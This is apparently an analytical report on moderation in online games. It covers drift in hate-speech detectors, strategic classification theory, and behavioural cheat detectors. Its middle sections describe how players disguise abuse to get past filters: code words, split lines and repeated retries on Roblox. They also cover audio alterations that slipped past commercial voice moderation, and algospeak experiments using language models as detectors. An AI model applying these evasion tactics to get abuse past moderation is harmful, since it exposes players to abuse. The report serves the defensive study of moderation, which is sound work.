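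Given the share of hateful posts, GPT-4o's two F1 scores determine its recall and false positive rate. Recall was about 80% in both 2017 and 2022. The false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%, but the 2017 figure is uncertain because that year's scores are consistent with a test set of only about 120 posts. If both rates had stayed at their 2017 values, the lower share of hateful posts would still have reduced F1 to about 0.64, accounting for more than three-quarters of the fall.

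The same calculation removes the decline in the team's own example, the open multilingual model mT0-large. Its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but its recall was about 48% and its false positive rate about 43% or 44% in both years. Recall did change for other models, falling from about 78% to 68% for FLAN-T5-large and rising from about 86% to 91% for GPT-3.5. Changes of this size could be due to chance because there were so few posts from 2017.

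GPT-4o's training data also run to October 2023, later than any of the posts. A drop in its score between 2017 and 2022 therefore could not show how well a detector handles language newer than its training data, which is the situation a studio faces.

The posts are also a poor sample of changing English. About 81% of the comments that Haber and colleagues labelled are in Indonesian and under 1% are in English. They machine-translated their data, including a 3,000-comment test set, to try out an English model, and this is apparently the "English version" that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used. Slang from 2017 and 2022 would have gone through the same translation system, which may have removed much of the change the experiment was meant to detect.

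Haber and colleagues labelled "online attacks", meaning anger or malice aimed at an identifiable target. Of these attacks, 71% target an individual and only 9% target a social group, as hate speech does. The language models were instead prompted to judge whether a post was "respectful" or "toxic", so a model that calls a comment toxic for its profanity can answer the prompt correctly and still be marked wrong. This could account for some of GPT-4o's false positives in every year. The annotators also found the task difficult, and all three agreed on only 49% of comments (kappa 0.31).

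### Word swaps, adversarial training and benchmarks

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new words directly, using 341 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The second sentence replaces the old word with a new one that means the same thing, so the right verdict is the same for both. Six of the 20 models, GPT-3.5 and five open models from the FLAN and mT0 families, changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs, and the highest rate was 16%. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% and Perspective on 2.9%.

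These rates show that some models are unstable, but they don't show that newness is the cause. The experiment never replaces one old word with another, so it can't show how often the same models would change their classifications after an ordinary rewording. It also provides little evidence about missed abuse, because only about 6% of the sentences, or some 20, are hateful. That share follows from the macro F1 of about 0.485 for models that labeled every sentence harmless.

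The team also tested adversarial training, in which people write examples meant to fool the current model, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. They compared four versions of RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, that had gone through one, two, three and four rounds. Average macro F1 on the dated Reddit posts was 0.60 after the first round, 0.55 after the second, 0.56 after the third and 0.59 after the fourth. On HateCheck, a fixed set of test sentences, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.95 over the same rounds. The extra rounds greatly improved performance on constructed examples but did not improve it on the Reddit posts.

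Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that undated benchmarks such as HateCheck don't reliably indicate how models perform over time. They ranked the 20 models on four benchmarks and on the dated posts, and found rank correlations between −0.15 and −0.28 when comparing each benchmark with the dated posts. All four 90% intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no relationship.

The figures also don't match the scores in the paper. Ranking the models by their published macro F1 gives correlations between the dated posts and each benchmark of about 0.70 for HateCheck, 0.70 for Dynabench, 0.75 for HateXplain and 0.66 for the Implicit Hate Corpus. The team may have ranked the models in some other way, but on the published scores, models that did well on undated benchmarks usually did well on the dated posts too. A studio could reasonably use such a benchmark to rule out weak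 models. To find out how fast the model it chooses loses accuracy, it would need dated chat from its own game, with recall and the false positive rate reported separately.

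## What does the theory of strategic classification predict?

Dated posts show how well a detector handles changes that weren't meant to evade it. When people do try to evade it, the theory of strategic classification predicts that the loss in accuracy depends on how much they gain by avoiding a flag compared with the effort or expense of doing so. A studio can recover much of that accuracy with a stricter rule, but honest players then have to work harder to avoid being flagged, or are wrongly flagged more often.

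### The model

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which opens with the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better in class. If the school starts admitting pupils partly on that basis, parents can fill their attics with unread books. The number of books then predicts a child's performance less well, and the rule stops working.

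The model is a game between a designer and a subject, here a studio and a player:

1. The studio publishes a rule f, which gives every possible input either +1 (no flag) or −1 (flag). It knows the cost c(x, y) of changing an input from x to y.
2. The player, whose original input is x, sees the rule, picks a new input Δ(x) and pays c(x, Δ(x)).
3. The studio applies its rule to the new input.
4. The verdict counts as correct if it matches the true label of the original input, h(x).

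The studio wants to maximise the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x). The player's best response is:

Δ(x) = the input y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

A player gains 2 when their label changes from −1 to +1, so a flagged player switches to the lowest-cost input that the rule clears if the cost of switching is less than 2. Everyone else keeps their original input. Hardt and colleagues call the highest accuracy the studio can reach against such players the strategic maximum.

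In this model, accuracy is measured on the original input, so honest people who adapt don't reduce it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that manipulation hurts the designer only when the person truly belongs to the bad class. An honest player who plays more cautiously to avoid a flag is still classified correctly, but a cheater who does the same is misclassified.

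### The result for separable costs

The main theorem covers separable cost functions, which have the form:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a value to every input. Moving to another input costs the increase in value, or nothing if the value falls. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and giving books away is free. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the strategic maximum, given enough labelled examples. It works even when the true rule h would be computationally hard to learn without gaming.

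This is because players only care about the cheapest input that the rule clears. If that input has price s, the rule clears everyone whose original input is worth more than s − 2, however complicated the rule is otherwise. The studio can therefore do just as well with a simple threshold on price, and only has to choose s. The algorithm tries a limited number of values, works out how many labelled examples each would get wrong once everyone had responded, and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

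The theorem assumes that the studio knows the cost function, that it has correct labels for inputs nobody has manipulated yet, and that all players face the same costs and respond perfectly to a rule they can see. It also guarantees only a result close to the strategic maximum, which may be low. If every player could reach every input at a cost of less than 2, any rule would clear either everyone or no one.

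Hardt and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get very close to the strategic maximum for every cost function unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They extend their method to cases where a person can choose the least costly of several separable routes, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of routes. A cheater who could switch to weaker settings, another cheat or a different style of play would have this kind of cost function.

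They also tested the algorithm on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. Their cost function represents a spammer's lost revenue, so removing a link is expensive and adding words is nearly free. They gave the algorithm a wrong version of this function and let simulated spammers respond according to the true one. The algorithm still beat a standard classifier, even when the spammers did only a little gaming. No actual spammer responded to either classifier, so the experiment shows that the method tolerates errors in the assumed costs, but not whether real people behave as the model assumes.

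### A worked example

Suppose a detector gives each player a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and flags everyone at or above a threshold. Cheaters' original scores are spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.0, and honest players' between 0 and 0.75. A player gains 1 unit of utility by escaping a flag and loses 0.5 for every 0.1 reduction in score, perhaps because a cheater has to set an aiming aid to a weaker level. A cheater will then lower the score by up to 0.2 to escape a flag.

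With a threshold of 0.75, the detector catches 83% of cheaters before they adapt (0.25 of the 0.30 range) and flags no honest players. Once they adapt, cheaters who started between 0.75 and 0.95 move just under the threshold, and the detector catches only the 17% who started higher.

The studio can anticipate this by lowering the threshold by the same 0.20, to 0.55. Cheaters who started above 0.75 can no longer get below the threshold, so the detector catches 83% again. If honest players adapted as the model assumes, those between 0.55 and 0.75 would also lower their scores and escape, and the detector would be exactly as accurate as if nobody had reacted. If honest players do not adapt, the detector flags 27% of them (0.20 of the 0.75 range).

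Raising the cost of evasion works better. At a cost of 20 per unit, a cheater will lower the score by at most 0.05, and a threshold of 0.70 catches 83% of cheaters.

| Cost per unit | Threshold | Cheaters caught after adapting | Honest players flagged if they do not adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 17% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 83% | 27% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 67% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 83% | 7% |

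For a threshold t, a gain v and a cost k per unit, the share of cheaters caught is (1 − t − v/k) / 0.3, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The gain and the cost affect this share only through their ratio, so halving the gain has the same effect as doubling the cost. At a threshold of 0.75, raising the cost from 5 to 20 increases the share from 17% to 67% without flagging any honest players, whereas lowering the threshold always flags some.

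The low base rate of cheating makes the stricter rule look worse. In the game from the first section, with 10,000 cheaters and 990,000 honest players, a threshold of 0.55 would flag about 8,300 cheaters and 264,000 honest players who had not adapted, for a precision of 3%. A threshold of 0.75 would catch only about 1,700 cheaters but flag no honest players, so it would be the better choice for a studio that bans automatically.

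The model also predicts that adapting cheaters will bunch just below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 and a cost of 5, two-thirds of all cheaters end up there. In the same game, cheaters would make up about 2% of the players scoring between 0.74 and 0.75 before they adapt and about 35% afterwards. A studio could look for this cluster in its own scores, although cheaters who had to guess the threshold would leave a safety margin and spread out more.

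### Honest people pay for a stricter rule

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove that the trade-off in this example is general. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost, to people who deserve a good verdict, of getting one. In the example, with a cost of 5 per unit, the burden is 0 at a threshold of 0.75, 0.03 at 0.65 and 0.13 at 0.55. Lowering the threshold by 0.2 instead of 0.1 makes the burden about four times as large, because the rule affects more honest players and they have to move further on average.

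Milli and colleagues start with the rule that would be most accurate if nobody gamed it. They prove that any rule with higher accuracy against gaming also imposes a higher social burden, assuming that looking more deserving always costs more and looking less deserving is free. They argue that an institution should usually choose a threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate against it. Earlier work had mostly considered those two thresholds.

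The burden on honest people can also be unequal, because one group may look more suspicious to begin with or find it harder to change. Under the assumptions of "The Social Cost of Strategic Classification", the gap in burden between the groups widens whenever the institution tightens its rule to gain accuracy. The paper illustrates this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the threshold for loans adds a greater burden for the Black borrowers.

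In a shooting game, the most skilled honest players would probably be the disadvantaged group, because their fast, accurate aim resembles a cheat's and they can look less suspicious only by playing worse.

### When the studio does not know the cost

A studio can set the right threshold in the example only because it knows the cost of evasion. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) study a designer who must guess this cost and has only one attempt. For any two different cost functions of the type they consider, they construct a population in which each has a perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one is wrong half the time under the other, however similar the two functions are.

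They chose that population to make the mistake as harmful as possible, so they also analyse a more ordinary case, with two equally large groups whose inputs follow bell curves. If the best classifier would be right 97.7% of the time, their formula implies that a designer whose estimate of how far people will move is off by one standard deviation gets 92% accuracy, and one whose estimate is off by two gets 75%.

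Misjudging the cost of a change causes the largest prediction errors when that cost is low, because the distance people move depends on the inverse of the cost. In the worked example, guessing a cost of 20 when it is really 21 puts the predicted movement off by 0.002. Guessing 2 when it is really 1 puts it off by 0.5, half the length of the scale. This matters for chat, where respelling a word takes the sender almost no effort.

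Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that underestimating the cost of evasion and setting a strict rule can also fail. A strict rule relies on honest players lowering their scores to avoid being wrongly flagged, and some of them cannot if the cost is higher than the designer assumed. Suppose the studio assumes a cost of 5 and sets the threshold at 0.55, but the true cost is 20. It catches every cheater, but honest players who started above 0.60 cannot get under the threshold, so it flags 20% of honest players even if all of them try to adapt. If it instead assumes 20 and the true cost is 5, its threshold of 0.70 catches only 33% of cheaters.

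Their remedy is to list all the plausible costs and choose the rule whose worst result over that list is least bad. They provide efficient algorithms for this, and the error bound holds even if the true cost changes later, as long as it stays on the list. A longer list makes the rule more cautious and the bound weaker.

In the worked example, suppose everyone adapts, and the studio wants to keep both the share of cheaters it misses and the share of honest players it flags as low as possible. If it knew the cost, it could hold both to about 5%. If it knew only that the cost was between 5 and 20, its best threshold would be about 0.56, and in the worst case it would miss 19% of cheaters or flag 19% of honest players.

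Studios have an advantage over this one-shot designer because they can change a threshold, watch how players respond and adjust it again. They can also look up the prices of cheats, which sellers advertise.

### Sellers adapt for their customers

Most of this theory models two players, a designer and the people it judges. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Strategic Evaluation* that this assumption is so central to the field that researchers often leave it unstated. They add society as a third player, to allow for evaluators whose aims differ from the public's. In game cheating, the most important third player is the cheat seller, who adapts to detection on behalf of thousands of customers.

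Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, studied 80 websites that sell cheats in Europe and North America. They estimate from web traffic and typical online purchase rates that 30,000 to 174,000 people buy from these sites each month, at prices from $10 to $240 a month. They found 1,681 customers online at once on one seller's Discord server. Most of the sites have a status page that shows whether each cheat currently works or risks detection.

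A cheat seller changes the cost of evasion in two ways. First, subscribers share the expense of getting past a new detector, so if an update costs $50,000 to develop and 2,000 subscribers pay for it, each pays $25. Second, each subscriber gets the whole improvement at once for a fixed price, whereas in the worked example each cheater decides how far to lower the score, and those with the highest scores give up. A detector may therefore catch most of a cheat's users one week and almost none the next.

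The status pages show changes of this kind. Collins and colleagues monitored nine sites for 37 days, during which The Finals, a team shooter, released a patch with anti-cheat upgrades. Five cheats went offline and came back after two to seven days. Over the whole period, cheats for Valorant were available 50% of the time on average and cheats for Counter-Strike 2 86% of the time. These figures depend on the sellers' honesty, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate their products' reliability.

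The researchers also tested the anti-cheat software of 11 games and found that its strength had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of cheats, where the maximum is 1. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with price (−0.10). This supports the prediction that better defences raise the cost of evasion, but the tests covered only software on the player's own computer, so they do not show how much a better behavioural detector would add to the price. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating in Online Multiplayer Games* (2025) similarly concludes that strong defences make cheating more expensive without ending it.

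It is uncertain how much sellers can afford to spend on adapting. Collins and colleagues estimate that the 80 sites together earn $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. Even the higher figure is about a seventieth of the lowest estimate by Intorqa, the security firm whose figures Activision cited. The study left out Asian sites and sales through forums, but a gap this large suggests that at least one estimate is far off.

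Activision also targets cheat sellers directly. It has pursued 375 resellers and sent 80 cease-and-desist letters, and 30 sellers have closed, according to Parreno (2026), in *Call of Duty Just Took Their Modern Warfare Vs. Cheaters To Their Front Door*. In the model, closing a seller raises the cost of evasion for all its customers at once, at least until they find another seller.

Buyers of the same cheat also affect one another, which the standard model leaves out. If a studio catches one of them, it can train its detector on that player's matches and find the others. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cases where one person's manipulation affects other people. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the people being classified settle into a single stable pattern of behaviour that the designer can compute in advance.

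### Other ways in which games differ

Studios do not show players their suspicion scores, so honest players usually do not know that they are close to a threshold. The last column of the table, where up to 27% of honest players are flagged, is therefore a better guide to behavioural detection than the standard model, in which all honest players adapt and avoid being flagged. Some researchers assume that only people in the bad class respond, which is closer to cheat detection.

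Chat is different, since players notice when a filter blocks a harmless message and can rephrase it. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models this for social media. Each user gains by following a popular but harmful trend and loses by departing from what they meant to say. Without a filter, users drift towards the trend until moving further would harm them more than it helps. With a filter, users whose original posts were acceptable stop at the edge of what it allows, so their posts bunch there as the cheaters do in the worked example. The filter limits how far people distort their views, but it also blocks some posts. The researchers tested this only on synthetic data.

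Studios also keep their rules secret, while the standard model assumes that everyone can read them. Podimata (2025) writes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, that people "seldom have full information" about the rules that judge them. People still try to adapt, according to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), and they may learn a rule gradually. Milli and colleagues describe self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest that a designer could tighten its rule in steps as people learn. Secrecy may therefore delay the losses in the worked example, but it also makes evasion harder for the studio to predict.

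The theorem of Hardt and colleagues also requires labelled training data collected before anyone adapted, but a studio that already runs a detector collects its data from players who have adapted to it. Podimata describes a workaround that treats each input as if it came from the worst original input that could have produced it. This again requires knowing how much people can change their inputs.

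Finally, the model assumes that adapting never changes a person's correct label. This is reasonable for a cheater who hides an aiming aid better. It is less reasonable for a player who replaces a threat with a mild complaint, since the message other players see is then harmless. Podimata distinguishes such real improvement from gaming, and Ahmadi and colleagues count it as a benefit of moderation when a user edits a harmful post to fit the rules. Even a cheater who weakens an aiming aid to escape a flag does less damage to other people's matches. The 17% in the worked example is the share of cheaters the detector catches, so it doesn't measure how much less harm the rest do because they have to hold back.

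Escaping a flag may also be worth little to cheaters. Intorqa found that banned players can cheaply buy new accounts, according to SecurityBrief UK, and it counted an average of 413,000 banned players a month across 15 games. If escaping were worth only 0.25 instead of 1 in the worked example, cheaters would lower their scores by just 0.05, and the detector would catch 67% of them at the original threshold. The model doesn't include cheaters returning on new accounts, so this result would look like a success for the studio even if all of those caught came back the next day.

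## How do players disguise abuse, and what limits them?

A player disguising an insult has to change it enough to get past the chat detector, but not so much that the target no longer understands it. In the previous section's cost model, lost meaning is part of the manipulation cost. Experiments with language models suggest that most kinds of disguise lose much of the meaning, but players of the same game probably understand disguised messages better than those models did. In chat from the gaming platform Roblox, some users kept rewording blocked messages until one got through.

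### Evasion against comprehension

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. Algospeak is wording altered so that moderation software misses the meaning but human readers still get it. The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and had GPT-4o pick the six words in each that most marked it as misinformation. One researcher then disguised these words, starting with the most important, to make five versions of each sentence with about 10% to about 50% of the wording disguised. Repeating this with seven kinds of disguise produced 700 items.

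Seven language models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, acted as both detectors and readers. As detectors, they judged whether each item contained misinformation. As readers, they tried to restore the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results. The curve for readers is:

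U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of disguise, U(d) is the share of readers who understand the message, β is the amount at which that share drops to half, and α sets how steeply it drops. The detection curve D(d) has the same shape but its own midpoint. A player who wants readers to understand a message and the detector to miss it would choose the d that maximises U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

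Detection and comprehension both usually fell as disguise increased. Detection dropped significantly in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise in the paper's table (42 in the text), and comprehension in 34 (33 in the text). A disguise is more useful to the sender if detection drops before comprehension. Code words got half of the sentences past the detectors after 1.7 to 3.7 substitutions, depending on the model, but the same models failed to restore half of the original words after only 0.5 to 1.2. Simple misspellings had the opposite problem, since GPT-4o-mini could restore most of them at every level of disguise but still flagged more than 80% of the sentences at the highest level.

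Detection dropped below half before comprehension did in only 7 of the 49 combinations, going by the fitted midpoints. All seven involved closed commercial models, which were generally better than open models at restoring words. The count is rough because some of the curves fit the data badly.

The reading test was also too strict because it required exact words. A person can understand an insult without being able to reconstruct its original wording, and a paraphrase that kept the whole meaning could still fail. No human readers took part, so the study probably understates how much disguise people can see through. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) also points that way, with an example of a disguised Chinese insult that GPT-4o misread but human annotators understood because they knew the cultural background.

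### Shared background

Fillies and colleagues use the term "majority understandable modulation" for the amount of disguise beyond which most readers lose the meaning. This limit is higher for people who share in-jokes, vocabulary or earlier conversations, because they can fill in what the disguise removes. In the formula, shared background raises β.

If the two curves are equally steep, the best amount of disguise is halfway between their midpoints, and its chance of success depends only on how far apart the midpoints are. The table uses made-up midpoints and a steepness of 1.5, which is close to several values fitted for GPT-4o-mini as a detector.

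| Readers' midpoint | Detector's midpoint | Best chance of being understood and not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% |

If a detector improves enough to catch abuse with one more level of disguise, but players also learn to understand one more level, the two changes cancel out. A studio could therefore improve its detector and see no benefit because its players had learned each other's codes in the meantime.

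Nobody appears to have measured these curves for game chat, and Fillies and colleagues say their results remain untested for hate speech. The results could differ in game chat. Players in a match know the same characters, maps and slang, and they have all just seen the same failed attack, so a vague remark about it may be enough to insult the person responsible. But lines of game chat are so short that disguising one word changes a quarter to a half of an average line. This corresponds to the upper levels in the study and leaves little text from which to guess the disguised word.

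How well players can disguise abuse also depends on the audience. Friends who play together every night can develop a private code, but an insult aimed at a stranger has to use vocabulary that all players of the game know, which a detector trained on that game's chat can also learn. Disguise should therefore work best in stable groups, or against a general-purpose detector that has never seen the game's slang.

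### What players do after a filter blocks them

Roblox users, many of them children, build and play one another's games. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) audits about 2 million chat messages from public servers of four popular games. The researchers recorded the chat window on video in 2024 and 2025 and turned the images into text. Roblox had replaced part of the message with hash marks in about 4% of the lines.

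To study evasion, the team read 12,612 messages from 94 users, chosen from users who had at least seven masked messages. These users often responded to a block by sending the same content in another form. Most often they split it over several lines, and some tried one variant after another to see what would pass. The researchers could usually tell the meaning from the surrounding conversation, even where the filter had masked part of it. A filter that judges each message separately can't use that context.

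The hash marks also help the sender by showing within a moment whether an attempt has failed. A chat user can therefore test the filter as often as they like until the platform punishes them for repeated violations, whereas a cheater who gets no such signal has to guess where the detection threshold is.

The audit doesn't show how often evasion succeeds or how common it is among ordinary users, because the team picked people whom the filter had blocked repeatedly. The software also discarded lines more than 85% similar to another line, which would remove some retries that differ by a letter or two. A child's spelling mistake or an error in reading the video can look like a deliberate disguise. The researchers note that they may not have recognised some younger users' slang, so they are most likely to have missed the disguises that depend most on shared background.

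*Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), Roblox's own account, reports experiments in which on-screen warnings and time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6%. The drop in filtered messages could mean that users became more polite or that they got better at disguising abuse. Disguise is a less likely explanation for the drop in penalties, because players who report a message have usually understood it.

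Windows Central's *Activision releases a disruptive behavior progress report* says Activision found that strict enforcement made some players more toxic in protest, while others became more discreet and used methods to avoid detection. Call of Duty's later *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports that since December 2024 repeat offences had dropped by more than 43% in Black Ops 6 and 38% in Warzone. A player who was punished once and then learned to disguise insults would count towards that drop, so the figures can't separate discretion from better behaviour.

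Some players avoid the trade-off between evading detection and being understood by moving to a place where nobody is checking. After Roblox tightened its text chat, some users spread harmful content through a game in which players paint graffiti, according to YugaTech's *Roblox Under Fire as Players Use Spray Paint! Game*, which cites CBS News. Riot Games said in its post on abusive chat that it planned to let League of Legends players report people who follow them from game chat into direct messages. Moving takes some effort but keeps the message clear, and a better detector in the original chat does not stop it.

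### The cost of blocking more

A studio can respond to disguise by blocking more words, including ordinary ones that players use as substitutes. This works badly when harmless uses of those words are common. For example, about 90% of the uses of "gg" in the Dota 2 chat described earlier were harmless.

Blocking a message that does break the rules can also remove useful information. In Roblox's example, a player swears while warning a friend about a monster behind them, and the friend sees only hash marks. Since March 2026, Roblox has used AI to rewrite profane messages in milder words, and it tells everyone in the chat when it does. The friend now gets the warning, and the sender still faces penalties for repeated swearing. At launch the feature covered only profanity.

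Players can also replace a blocked word with a new one. The new term is hard to understand at first, but it gets clearer as more players learn it and may eventually be as clear as the word it replaced. Fillies and colleagues argue that moderators still gain when they push abusers away from loose paraphrase and towards fixed codes, because the abusers must then invent a code and teach it to their audience. Once thousands of players know a term, the studio's staff can also find and label it.

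Another option is to judge whole conversations, which Kaushik and Hasan recommend at least for users whom the filter has often blocked, but this can cause many false alarms. They tested four language models on 2,000 blocks of 50 messages, and the best, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had a recall of 71% and a precision of 31%. More than two-thirds of the conversations it flagged were harmless. That precision was acceptable for choosing material for researchers to read, but it would be far too low for automatic penalties.

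Roblox says that very large models are too slow for live chat and often produce more false positives, so it uses one only when its smaller, specialised models are uncertain about a message. According to Roblox, the combined system catches more disguised text and has cut missed cases of users sharing or requesting personal information by a factor of 20. Roblox gives no such figure for insults and doesn't say how many harmless messages the system blocks.

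### Disguise in voice chat

Modulate, which makes ToxMod, claims that players cannot trick voice moderation. In *Winning the toxicity arms race*, its chief executive, Pappas, argues that respelling a word hides it from a text filter while people can still read it, but mispronouncing a word also makes it harder for listeners to understand. In terms of the two curves, he claims that comprehension always drops at least as early as detection. As evidence, he says that some players test ToxMod whenever it arrives in a new game and that "we inevitably catch it".

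Modulate can only count the attempts it notices, so this anecdote can't show that every attempt fails. The argument also covers only how speech sounds. Players can say a code word as easily as they can type it, and Pappas acknowledges that voice tools need updates for new vocabulary.

Independent evidence contradicts the general claim. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, studied 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok that people had apparently altered to get past moderation. They reproduced 14 kinds of alteration and applied them to abusive speech, sexual content and spam, most of it generated by text-to-speech software. They tested five commercial moderation tools, each only on clips it had flagged before alteration. On average, the tools missed 17% to 51% of the altered versions. For English abuse alone, the published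 miss rates average about 35% for Gladia and 16% for AssemblyAI.

Three annotators rated a sample of the altered clips at an average of 4.91 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.29 for recognisability, so the alterations hid many clips from the software but not from listeners. However, these averages cover all kinds of alteration, while the tools' errors were concentrated in a few, some of which may have been harder to understand. The annotators also didn't hear the clips during a match, with gunfire and other players talking.

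Several of the alterations need audio software, which makes them harder to use when speaking live. One kind that needs no software still got 13% to 46% of English clips past the two tools. Wang and colleagues did not test ToxMod, which might do better because it doesn't rely on the transcript alone. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of it against disguised speech.

They also used altered clips to retrain a voice classifier that Roblox has released publicly. Judging from the published percentages and the size of the test set, the classifier missed about 171 of 300 altered insults before retraining and about 22 afterwards. It also flagged more of the altered but harmless clips, about 12 of 300 compared with 4 before. These counts are small, but if the real rate did triple, it would matter in a game where most speech is harmless. If 2% of clips were abusive, a false positive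 rate of 4% would produce about 39 wrong flags for every 20 abusive clips, even if the classifier caught all 20.

Activision's newest voice figures don't settle the question either. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure* that harmful voice chat reached about 40% fewer players in Black Ops 7 and Warzone than in comparable earlier periods, and that there were about half as many disruptive speakers. Activision credits its investment in moderation. But if it measured exposure with the same system that players may be trying to evade, the figures leave out any abuse the system missed.

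## Why is cheating hard to recognise from how someone plays?

A behavioural detector uses only how someone plays, and a cheater who holds back can play much like a very good honest player. In tests of several detectors on the Counter-Strike shooting games, the most cautious one flagged about 1% of honest players' fights but missed 39% of cheaters' fights. The least cautious caught 73% to 85% of cheaters but flagged at least a quarter of honest players. These tests show little about how well the detectors would work on a new game, against a new cheat or after a year of patches.

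### What the detectors measure

*Identify As A Human Does* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes HAWK, a detector modelled on how experts review suspects in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO). Experts watch the match from the suspect's point of view, check the suspect's statistics, and ask whether the shooting fits the rest of the play. HAWK has a model for each of these steps. The first processes the sequence of the player's movements, shots, spending and grenades. The second uses 28 statistics per match, such as average reaction time and how often the player kills through walls or smoke. The third compares the player's understanding of the game with their results in combat, because someone who moves like a beginner and aims like a professional is suspicious. HAWK then combines the three outputs and applies a threshold.

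XGuardian, a newer detector from the same research group, uses only the aiming angles described in the first section. It covers both aimbots, which aim for the player, and wallhacks, although the two can leave nearly opposite traces. An aimbot may make abrupt corrections, while a wallhack user may hardly move their aim before a kill because they are already pointing at where the opponent will appear.

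Loo, Lužkov and Burelli (2025), in *AntiCheatPT*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on Counter-Strike 2 (CS2). Its input is four seconds of play around each kill, with 44 numbers for each of 256 ticks. These include how much noise the victim was making, since an honest player can shoot through smoke at someone they have heard. Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues (2026), in *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection*, built YAACS, an aimbot detector for CS:GO. It scores sequences of up to 128 ticks, about one second of a fight.

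### Cautious cheaters and excellent players

Cheaters who play more like humans tend to gain a smaller advantage, but they can also be harder to detect. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that honest players' aiming skill follows a bell curve and that the game has the same 10,000 cheaters and 990,000 honest players as in the first section. If all the cheaters aim four standard deviations better than the average honest player, flagging everyone at or above that level catches all of them and only about 31 honest players. If they hold back and aim 1.64 standard deviations above average, a threshold that catches them all also flags the best 5% of honest players, or 49,500 people, so about five out of six flagged players would be innocent.

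Zhang and colleagues argue in their XGuardian paper that cheaters cannot escape this trade-off. If they keep an unfair advantage, the detector will recognise how they play, and if they imitate ordinary players perfectly, they will gain nothing, because good honest players can beat them. This is convincing for a cheater who imitates the average player, but honest players vary a great deal, and a weak player who imitates a strong one gains a lot while staying within the range of honest play. In the example, the cautious cheaters still aim better than 95% of honest players. Studies have shown that cheats that imitate human play can defeat detectors and keep some advantage, although Dhinge and colleagues note in their survey that a stronger aimbot was caught.

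HAWK responds to this problem by comparing a player's shooting with their game sense instead of with the average player's shooting. This helps least when the cheater is already good at the game. XGuardian makes the same criticism of an earlier method that looked for players whose results were too good for their skill.

Cheat detectors sometimes flag excellent honest players. XGuardian's false positives included seasoned players, and when four experienced reviewers each judged two of these cases, one of their eight verdicts was also wrong. Dhinge and colleagues describe an earlier system, Aimdetect, that first separated cheaters and excellent players from everyone else, then used a second classifier to tell those two groups apart. Its false positive rate was as low as 0.7%.

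### How accurate the detectors are

The table gives results on test data, calculated from published counts where possible. XGuardian's published averages don't include the number of cheaters it caught, but its accuracy, precision and F1 together imply that it caught about 96 of 127 cheaters and flagged about 178 of 1,754 honest players. The last column applies each detector's recall and false positive rate to a game in which 1% of cases are cheating.

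| Detector | What it scores | Recall | Honest cases flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, aimbots | Player in a match | 73% | 28% | 22% | 3% |
| HAWK, wallhacks | Player in a match | 85% | 25% | 27% | 3% |
| XGuardian | Player in a match | 76% | 10% | 35% | 7% |
| AntiCheatPT | Single kill | 63% | 3% | 85% | 17% |
| YAACS | Fight | 61% | 1% | 96% | 39% |

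Precision is much lower in the last column because cheaters made up 7% to 27% of the test cases. No studio could ban players automatically at these rates, and the HAWK and XGuardian papers both say that people must check every flag.

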